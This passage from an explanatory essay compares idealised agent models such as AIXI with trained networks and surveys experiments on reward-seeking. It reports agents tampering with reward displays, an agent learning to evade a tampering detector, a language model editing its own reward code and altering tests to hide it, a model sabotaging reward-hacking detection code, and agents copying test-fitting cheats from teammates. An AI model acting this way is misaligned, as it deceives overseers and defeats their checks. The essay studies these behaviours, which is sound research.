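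Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said that when he describes an agent as believing that reward comes from winning at chess, and someone else says it just wants to win at chess, they mean the same thing. In his terms, Turner's cleaning robot is so biased towards the distal hypothesis that it never considers the proximal one, so the third assumption fails. The game example supports the first assumption for agents that must learn new tasks from reward as they go. But an agent could be good at finding out what earns points and still never consider that the points come from a memory cell it could edit. Neither side offered a measurement of whether training produces a strong enough bias against that idea.

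It also matters whether the agent can observe its reward after training. Cohen's agent keeps treating reward as information about its goal, but developers often stop giving rewards once they deploy a network. Cohen expects agents that can't see reward to be less useful for some tasks, so developers may have a reason to keep providing it.

### Models that have read about reward

Language models undermine one of Turner's arguments. He had assumed that a network would develop other values before it could think about reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about reward until it was too late for them to become the network's main motive. But a language model learns what reward is from its training text, before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew the argument and said he considered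 reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. Another of his reasons is that models may read that smart AIs always seek reward and imitate the stereotype.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless developers deliberately train for one. To prove him wrong, a trained model would have to choose more reward over a completed task more than 70% of the time in a variety of settings, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner says hard-coding the answers to a set of tests doesn't count, because that is reward hacking without tampering. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" doesn't settle the question either. The model might only want to do well, or it might want reward for the sake of some other goal.

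One reader replied that models like OpenAI's o3 already optimise for reward in a "very weak sense". They seem to aim to solve the task, but what they treat as a solution is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, since it can include tampering with the tests. The reader doubted that o3 would interfere with its own reward circuit if it could, but thought stronger versions of this tendency could be dangerous for similar reasons.

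*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that fits this kind of case. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's beliefs about what a grader rewards change its behaviour. The paper reports that this tendency grew over one reinforcement learning run of o3. The definition includes models that seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else. It doesn't require the model to touch the reward signal, so Turner's prediction could be correct even if reward-seeking in this sense became common. The paper also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards, and a reward-seeking model can behave well because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

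Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training might produce reward-seeking. Wanting reward is a simple goal that applies to every task, so training could reinforce it in more situations than any task-specific motive. It also needs less reasoning than scheming, in which a model earns reward only to protect some long-term plan. But other motives have the same advantages, such as caring about reward for the whole episode (the set of actions that share a reward), about the return that reinforces the current action, or about being deployed.

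Training often can't distinguish a model that cares about the return on its current action from one that cares about the total reward for the episode. If a model takes three actions and gets a single reward of 1 at the end, then without discounting, each action has a return of 1, which is also the episode's total, so the two models will behave identically. If the reward comes right after the first action instead, the later actions have a return of 0 even though the episode's total is still 1, and the two models may start to behave differently.

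Redwood Research argues that the dangers differ too. A model that cares only about reward in a short episode has little time to take over anything, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough time. A model that wants to stay deployed, and would give up reward to do so, wouldn't count as a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, but developers might find it harder to detect.

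## When does a conclusion about an idealised agent apply to a trained system?

Cohen and Turner agreed about AIXI but disagreed about trained networks, because a conclusion about AIXI reaches a network only by analogy. The argument has the following form:

1. The model has some property, such as seizing its reward signal.
2. The system resembles the model in certain respects.
3. Therefore the system has that property too.

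A proof can establish the first premise. The second is harder to justify, because any two things resemble each other in some respects. AIXI, a trained network and a vending machine all turn inputs into outputs. A result about AIXI applies to the network only if the network shares the properties the proof relied on. The parcel machine, for example, cheats when the operator rarely catches cheats, because it compares the long-run reward for cheating with the long-run reward for working. For that result to apply to a real sorting machine, the real machine can have millions of states instead of two, but it must make the same comparison, or at least act as if it did.

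### Models that are known to be false

Other sciences face the same problem. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) discusses what scientists can learn from highly simple and idealised models. An idealisation can leave something out, such as the colour of a pendulum, or distort it, for example by assuming that people are perfectly rational. AIXI does both, since it leaves out the agent's body and assumes unlimited computing power.

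Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model "embedded" if it applies a well-confirmed theory and "autonomous" if it doesn't. A model of one planet orbiting the Sun is embedded. It leaves out every other planet, but it applies Newtonian mechanics, which a physicist can also use to work out how much the other planets matter. Their main example of an autonomous model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two colours live on a grid and move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The grid soon separates into single-colour blocks, although no agent has a preference for segregation. The model leaves out income and education, and it gives us no way to work out how much they mattered in Chicago.

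Reutlinger and colleagues argue that a toy model embedded in a well-confirmed theory can explain how something actually happens, if certain conditions hold, while some autonomous models, which have no such theory behind them, are best read as showing how it could happen. The agent models in alignment are autonomous by this standard, because expected utility theory is mathematically well developed but isn't a well-confirmed theory of what trained networks do. The coffee robot therefore shows how a machine could resist shutdown without a survival instinct. This refutes the claim that such resistance is impossible, but we can't infer from it what a particular network will do.

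### From exact code to an ideal nobody can run

In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, contrasts two reasons for studying ideal agents. Some theorists hope to turn their theory into working code. Wyeth usually wants an abstract model of a superintelligent agent from which he can draw conclusions about safety. A reply to the post turns this contrast into a four-level scale.

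| Level | What the theorem is about | How the real system compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact algorithm in the AI | It is the same, and a computer could check the proof against the code |
| 2 | An algorithm that is feasible in theory but impractical | The code is conceptually very close, and there are good arguments that the differences don't affect safety |
| 3 | An algorithm that inspired the real one | Heuristics do much of the work, as in DQN compared with basic Q-learning |
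| 4 | An ideal that nobody could run, such as AIXI | It bears little direct resemblance, but there is some reason to expect similar properties |

The reply adds that the scale combines two questions: how strong the argument is for comparing the theorem's subject with the real code, and how strong the evidence is for the formal statement itself. The argument for the comparison can range from solid evidence to intuition. For the formal statement, a theorist may have a full proof, or may only have proved something related and failed to find a counterexample. A later addition to the reply raises the questions of how well justified and testable the model's assumptions are, and whether they assume away the core of the problem.

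The reply places only AIXI on the scale. The table below also gives rough placements for the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems, each for a large trained network.

| Formal claim | Level | Evidence for the claim | What one could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI seizes its reward signal | 4 | Ring and Orseau's arguments, which assume a delusion box the agent believes in | Whether the network picks actions for the reward it expects |
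| A robot unsure of what a human wants leaves its off switch alone | 4 | A full proof | How often the human errs, and whether the network defers more when it is less sure |
| Most shuffled goals favour keeping options open | 4 | A full proof | How often training produces the intended goal |

All three are at level 4, but for different reasons. AIXI is there because nobody can run it. The off-switch game is so simple that a programmer could write a robot to play it in a few lines of code, and the theorem would be at level 1 for that robot. The theorem is at level 4 for a language model because nobody has written a probability distribution over human preferences, or a rule for acting on one, into the model. The level therefore depends on the system as well as the theorem.

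The power-seeking theorems describe optimal policies but not how an agent finds them. Turner and Tadepalli's version is closer to real systems because it requires only that changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices. Developers could test this by retraining a network with different rewards. But the practical conclusion also depends on counting all the settings equally, which a successful test wouldn't justify.

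The last column also shows that a full proof doesn't make a claim about a network more reliable if the proof's assumptions are doubtful, as with Carey's sign error.

For safety, the reply recommends getting as close to level 1 as possible, although another commenter thought it unrealistic to do better than level 3 or 4. One way to get closer is to prove things about how the system uses a heuristic instead of about the heuristic itself. For example, a neural network might suggest delivery routes for a truck, along with evidence that each route avoids weak bridges. A simple program checks the evidence and rejects any route that fails. The proof then has to cover only the checker, so nobody needs to understand how the network works. But the checker can enforce only requirements that somebody has managed to specify, and nobody has yet specified "do what people want".

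### Does failure in the ideal case prove more than success?

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using an idealised model to predict why a safety plan won't work. But to conclude that a plan will work, he would need to know that the model still applies after vast increases in intelligence.

The claim that a plan is safe for every reward maximiser is false if the plan fails for AIXI, even though AIXI is impractical. But a plan that works in one model may fail in another.

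A plan that fails for an ideal agent can still work for a weaker one. Suppose the plan is to inspect the parcel machine and switch it off if it cheats, and that each new version is twice as good at hiding its cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine cheats only if its chance of being caught is below about 22%.

| Version | Chance of being caught | Value of working | Value of cheating | What it does |
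|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10 | 5.5 | Works |
| Second | 25% | 10 | 9.2 | Works |
| Third | 12.5% | 10 | 14.1 | Cheats |
| Ideal | 0% | 10 | 30 | Cheats |

Someone who analysed only the ideal machine would correctly conclude that inspection eventually fails, but would miss that it works for the first two versions. The owners could safely use those versions while they improved their inspections. They would also need a way to notice when the machine was approaching the threshold, and analysing the ideal case doesn't provide one.

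Tětek and colleagues showed that small flaws can make a self-modifying agent drift from a goal that a perfectly rational agent would keep, so the ideal agent isn't always the most dangerous case.

A weaker system may differ from AIXI in kind as well as in ability. If Turner is right that trained networks don't become AIXI even in the limit, a plan that fails for AIXI because AIXI pursues reward might still work for a trained network, however capable the network becomes.

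The asymmetry therefore holds for plans meant to work at any level of capability, provided the system shares the feature that makes the plan fail. For a more modest plan, failure in the ideal case still shifts the burden of proof to the plan's defenders, who should be able to say what difference between their system and the ideal agent makes the plan work. Cohen's short planning horizon and sealed room are such differences, and engineers can check whether a system has them.

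### What AIXI leaves out

Wyeth thinks unlimited computing power is a roughly appropriate assumption for an agent much smarter than anything it needs to interact with. AIXI also makes assumptions about the agent's place in the world, and these don't obviously become more accurate as the agent gets smarter.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain these assumptions using two characters. Alexei, like AIXI, is separate from the world he acts on. He plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is in the same position as any real AI system. She is part of the world she is trying to change and smaller than it, so she can't store a complete model of it. She has no clear boundary with fixed inputs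 and outputs. She can also think about and improve herself, and she is made of parts that might work against her.

AIXI can't consider the possibility that it is part of the world. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, at least approximately, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world containing a second AIXI. Nothing that happens in the environment can change AIXI's policy, either. AIXI can foresee an event that cuts off its reward, but not one that changes how it makes decisions.

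Even easy choices are hard to formalise when the agent is part of its world, as Demski and Garrabrant show with the "five-and-ten problem". An agent that knows its own source code can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

Such a proof exists for the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If the agent proved this, it would take the $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, you can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent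 will therefore find the proof and take the $5.

AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it treats each action as an input from outside and never needs to predict its own choice. The example depends on an agent that searches for logical proofs about itself, so it doesn't show that trained networks will turn down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant present it as a gap in the theory. People take the $10, but nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how they make that choice.

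### Attempts to put AIXI into its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies perhaps the most direct fix. The paper's agent, "joint AIXI", uses Solomonoff's prior to predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on an extremely simple environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives to them stays above a fixed positive number.

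Normalising Solomonoff's distribution is a small change that partly repairs this. The distribution assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. For example, it might give the next bit a 30% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 0, with the other 60% assigned to stopping. Normalising scales up the first two numbers until they add to 100%, which gives 75% and 25%. With this change, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether it can also learn random environments is an open problem.

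The failure is less serious than it sounds because, in the proof, an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

They are more optimistic about reflective AIXI, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant also worked. Its hypotheses include AIXI's, plus machines that can consult a special "oracle". The agent itself can be one of these machines, so it can consider worlds that contain it. A program can approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs. But the agent still has no fixed limit on computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to its own thinking.

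How much AIXI's lack of a body matters depends on the conclusion. The argument that AIXI will wirehead requires only that its actions can affect its future inputs, which its equation allows. Conclusions about protecting its hardware or its goals require an agent that can be damaged or changed. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents and Everitt and colleagues' self-modifying agents partly meet this requirement, although the mortal agents' computation still happens outside their environment.

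For trained networks, the most important thing an idealised model leaves out may be the agent's parts. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search over a rich enough set of possibilities may find another optimiser with its own aims. Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers are an example in which the search is training. AIXI maximises in a single step and has no parts that could have other aims, so it can't help us decide whether a network will pursue the objective used to train it.

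### From what an agent can do to what it contains

Another way to justify comparing a model with a real system is to prove that every system with some observable property must also have a particular structure. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* says that describing existing agents requires a result of this kind, whereas designing an ideal agent requires finding only one design with the right properties. With such a result, researchers could measure what a trained network can do and deduce its internal structure.

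Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can almost always reconstruct the relevant causes and effects from its decisions alone. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who must assess them without any practice on the new ward. To do this well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

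Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment. It therefore covers diagnosis but not the parcel machine or the coffee robot, whose actions change their environment. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the second assumption.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act on their environment. The agent receives a goal as input, much as a chatbot receives an instruction, and does reasonably well at any goal made up of several steps. The paper shows how to work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first.

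Suppose a robot has to open a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. It will try the door ten times, and before it starts it must commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. If *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. If *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches goals between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens on between about 64% and 74% of attempts. With 100 attempts, the range is only about one percentage point wide.

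Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow the agent to fall short of the best possible success rate by a fraction δ. For goals with up to *n* steps, the error in each estimated probability *P* is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 11 steps in the sticky door example, the probabilities inferred from its choices can be off by up to 0.22. If it does as well on goals of up to 101 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.07. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, the maximum error is 0.06 when the goals run up to 1,001 steps. But if an agent only pursues immediate results, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model in this sense.

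The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, and that the agent can observe all of it and doesn't choose at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, allows random choices, and extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment. For example, if one bet has a 75% chance of success and another has 25%, an agent that loses at most 2% of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong bet at most 3% of the time. It must therefore have some way of telling the two situations apart. Nayebi stresses that this covers only distinctions that the tasks test. If no task depends on whether a door is red or blue, good performance doesn't show that the agent knows the door's colour.

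An agent with one narrow goal can act optimally while knowing very little about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. With *n* states and *m* actions, the observer learns *n* log₂ *m* bits. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

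### A map without a destination

These theorems show that someone could extract a world model from an agent's behaviour. They don't show that the agent stores the model as a map or consults it when planning, although the phrase "contains a world model" suggests this. Richens and colleagues state this limit explicitly. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that every successful controller has a model of what it controls, but its definition allows the model to be trivial and depends on how an observer interprets the controller.

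*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether language models have world models, and cites LeCun's view that current language models lack them in principle. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that if a language model reliably achieved long, varied goals in an environment that met the theorem's assumptions, its behaviour would have to encode an accurate model of that environment. The two sides could therefore measure how reliably language models achieve such goals, though the theorem doesn't settle the dispute by itself.

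We can infer very little about an agent's goals from the fact that it has a world model. An agent that collects diamonds and one that collects rocks need the same map of the grid. In the work of Richens and colleagues, whoever tests the agent sets the goal. A network might perform well because it follows instructions, or because it expects obedience to serve some other aim, and the theorem applies in both cases. Harwood and colleagues' figure of *n* log₂ *m* bits is likewise the same for every reward function that doesn't treat all states alike.

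The theorems therefore support attributing something like AIXI's beliefs to a capable agent, but not AIXI's objective or decision rule, and the arguments about wireheading and shutdown depend on those as well.

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an AI that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always chooses what it believes is best. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the AI prefers A. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure.

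Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the AI might have learned. The models agree on everything anyone could observe in training but disagree about the new patients:

| What the AI might have learned | A works in training | B works in training | A works with the new drug | B works with the new drug | Choice for new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% | A |
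| Second model | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% | B |

Sometimes the training data allow an observer to rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in training. In the medical example, only two patients in five had good blood pressure without the drug, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

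## What have experiments on trained systems found?

Experimenters can tell whether a trained system pursues reward or the task its developers set only when the two conflict. If the only way to earn reward is to do the task, good performance is consistent with either aim. Few experiments have created such a conflict, and the clearest of them used small agents in simulated worlds. Experiments on language models have mostly tested related behaviour, such as cheating on tests, resisting shutdown or using files without permission.

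### History: agents that could move their own reward (2020)

On the diamond grid, the standard agent changes its reward function because it scores every plan by the reward it will actually receive. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which researchers can check whether training produces an agent like this. The agent's reward is the distance between two blocks. At each step, a program calculates the correct reward and moves one of the blocks to display it. The agent can also push or throw the blocks, like any other object in the world. The simulator separately records the correct reward where the agent can't change it, so researchers can measure how far the observed reward departs from it.

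In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in this world. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 but ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the number on the blocks ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
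|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewarded by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, given the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. The agent in the top row gave up almost all its apples for a high number on the blocks, as the formal argument predicts. Most figures are averages of two training runs. The standard agents varied by about 20% between runs, but the gap is far larger.

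This experiment separates reward from the task, and the standard agent increased its reward instead of doing the task. That is close to what Turner means by a reward optimizer. But the agent repeatedly encountered the blocks during training, and every high reading reinforced whatever it had just done. It may have learned a habit of moving blocks instead of an aim of raising its reward. Researchers could test this by displaying the reward on a different object after training, since an agent with only the habit would keep moving the blocks.

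The approval agents learn from a supervisor who scores each action for its long-term merit. They pick the action with the best score now and ignore future scores. Uesato and colleagues found that these agents tampered when their route to the apples took them past the blocks, but did not go looking for the blocks. This fits Cohen's expectation that a short planning horizon makes tampering less attractive. It also shows that a short horizon does not prevent tampering when the opportunity is one step away.

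Decoupling deals with those opportunities. The agent draws two actions from its policy, takes one, and asks the supervisor about the other. It learns only from the answer. Suppose it can work, which deserves a score of 1, or push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An ordinary approval agent hears 1 after working and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push. The decoupled agent hears the following:

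| Action it takes | Score if it asks about working | Score if it asks about pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if it does each half the time | 6 | 5 |

Working still comes out ahead by 1, which is the correct difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally for the policy-gradient version:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

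Here δ is the correct score for action *k* in situation *s*, *c* is the amount that tampering adds, and π is the agent's policy, as in REINFORCE. The *c* term drops out because it doesn't depend on which action the agent queries, and the gradients that multiply it average to zero.

This theorem is about the update the training program makes, so it is much closer to the code than a theorem about AIXI. The agent's 6% tampering rate matches the rate of the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. But the proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every answer. If tampering replaced every answer with the same number, the agent would learn nothing. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network that had learned from the true reward, and a human supervisor would probably be less reliable.

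The penalty in the second row is the kind of safeguard term LeCun wanted for the coffee robot. Its detector fired in 98% of episodes when the researchers tried it on a separate standard agent, but an agent that trained against the detector learned to tamper without setting it off in 46% of episodes. Separately, when the researchers left a statistical correction out of decoupled Q-learning, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. Someone who knew only the agent's objective couldn't have predicted that difference.

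### History: skilled pursuit of the wrong goal (2021)

The theorems about optimal policies assume that an agent pursues the reward in the model. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what trained networks pursue when the reward no longer occurs together with something that had always accompanied it. They compared two explanations of a network's behaviour in a new setting: that it is acting to maximise some reward function, or that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. If the behaviour is more probable under the first explanation but the network earns little of the intended reward, they call the failure goal misgeneralisation. They calculated these probabilities explicitly for a small grid world, and judged the larger games by observing the networks' behaviour and running follow-up tests.

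One of these games was CoinRun, where the agent ran past a coin that testers had moved. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When researchers gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape or shape to colour.

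A third game is relevant to instrumental convergence. The agent gets reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, and it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. An optimal agent would have collected only the keys it could use. The power-seeking theorems wouldn't predict this surplus collecting, since they derive the value of a resource from the final goal.

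Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun network didn't have one consistent goal. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin. A fully specified agent has a single utility function by definition, so it can't represent this mismatch.

An agent that runs past the coin neither gets the reward nor completes the task. The results therefore support Turner's point that training also selects for whatever accompanies reward. They are weaker evidence about Cohen's agent, which treats reward as information. These networks had no memory, so, like the network that keeps choosing the left lever, they could not detect that the usual reward had failed to arrive.

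*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a given environment. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a thousand. An agent that ignores those levels loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so training may never correct it, but its regret in those levels is as large as it can be. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with the usual method misgeneralised. Regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theorem describes.

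### History: a language model that edited its reward code (2024)

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model that learns mild ways of pleasing a grader goes on to tamper with the reward itself. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattering a user's political views and later by falsifying a checklist. They then gave it a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit a file containing the code for its own reward.

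The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. In seven of those trials, it also altered tests in a way that would have hidden the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks lowered the rate, but not to zero.

A reward maximiser that understood the file and saw no drawback to editing it would have done so every time. The result is therefore far from both the formal prediction and Turner's threshold of 70%. It does refute the idea that models will tamper only after practising that exact act. The motive remains unclear, because the training might teach a model to want reward, but it might also teach a general habit of taking shortcuts.

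### What training on hackable tasks teaches

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied this kind of spillover in more realistic training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of runs.

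The model of a reward maximiser predicts the cheating but does not predict the other behaviours, such as cooperating with a malicious request, which earned no reward in training. Training that strengthens one behaviour can change a policy in many situations at once, whereas AIXI's decision rule stays the same whatever rewards it receives.

The researchers then added a line to the training instructions stating that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. With the same rewards and nearly the same rewarded behaviour, the network learned something different. This is good evidence for Turner's view that what reward strengthens depends on the thinking that led to the rewarded behaviour. The experiment doesn't test whether the model wants reward, because a model that had only learned to cheat whenever it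 could would have done the same.

### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

All the formal agents considered so far decide alone or with a human, but companies now run language models in teams whose members read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rule.

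Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Its rate of cheating depended heavily on what it had seen.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates, working alone | 7% |
| Only a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
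| An accepted cheat and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had read and almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from different experiments with slightly different instructions, so small gaps between them mean little. The 94% comes from teams in which agents saw whatever their real teammates had done. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have made both the teammates and the agents watching them more likely to cheat. But Vaid ran other experiments in which the record contained a real cheater's code from an earlier team and only one feature of the record changed between conditions. In one of these, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted".

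The parcel machine, a model of a single agent, predicts part of this. It cheats when it estimates that the chance of being caught is low, and an accepted cheat is evidence that the chance is low. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% belief that the grading is lax, meaning that it accepts 95% of cheats instead of 5%. After one accepted cheat, the agent should raise that belief to 68%. So a large jump in cheating is roughly what we would expect from an agent that wants its work accepted.

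The same calculation fails for rejected cheats. After seeing one, the agent should lower its belief from 10% to 0.6% and become more honest than it was alone. But about a third of the agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected, and in another experiment most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat. Agents working without teammates cheated in 4 of 60 cases, and in 12 of 60 when they saw a snippet of cheating code with no explanation of where it came from. A modeller could account for this effect by assuming that the agent doesn't know all its options at the start. That would explain why a cheat becomes available to the agent, but not why the agent uses it after learning that it gets rejected.

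Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, much as people litter more where others have littered. One comparison supports this over the explanation that agents calculate what will be accepted. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record showed it as a teammate's, but 72 of 84 did when the record showed the identical cheat as their own earlier attempt. An agent that cares only about getting its work accepted should find its own success at least as informative as a teammate's. Vaid also looked inside an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlap, so this evidence is weak.

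### Reward or the task?

The agents in these experiments received only a label, not a reward. An agent that cheats still chooses a passing mark over a correct program, so the test does make agents choose between something like reward and the task. Turner wouldn't count this, because the agents fitted their answers to a test and did not tamper with the process that produced the marks.

Højmark and colleagues' broader definition of reward-seeking fits this design better, because it requires only that a model act differently when its beliefs about the grader change. Vaid's sentence about acceptance comes close to testing this, since it describes how the marking works without changing the problem or the rule. The cheating rate was about 6% among team agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence, and 44% among single agents who saw the sentence. By that definition, this model is to some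 degree reward-seeking.

Another of Vaid's edits points the other way. It added a note to the record that the visible test was faulty. The note gives an agent no new information about which programs get accepted, since the record already shows the cheat passing, but it does indicate which program is correct. An agent that wants only acceptance should ignore the note, while one that wants to do the task and had taken the test as a guide should stop cheating. With the note, gpt-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra did so 32% of the time instead of 61%, but gpt-5.6-luna still copied it 81% of the time, down from 95%. So about half of the first two models' cheating may have come from a mistaken idea of the task, and most of the third model's didn't. This reading isn't certain, because an agent might also take the note as a hint that somebody disapproved.

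One model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cheat at all. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test. It had the same information and opportunity as the OpenAI models, so incentives alone can't explain why it behaved differently.

### What a single-agent model can't represent

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and no agent's work carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

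We can use a model of a single agent to predict how that agent responds to what it sees. To predict how far the cheating will spread, we also need to know which agents see which other agents' work, because each agent's output becomes another's input. AIXI is poorly suited to this because its hypotheses don't include any world that contains a second AIXI.

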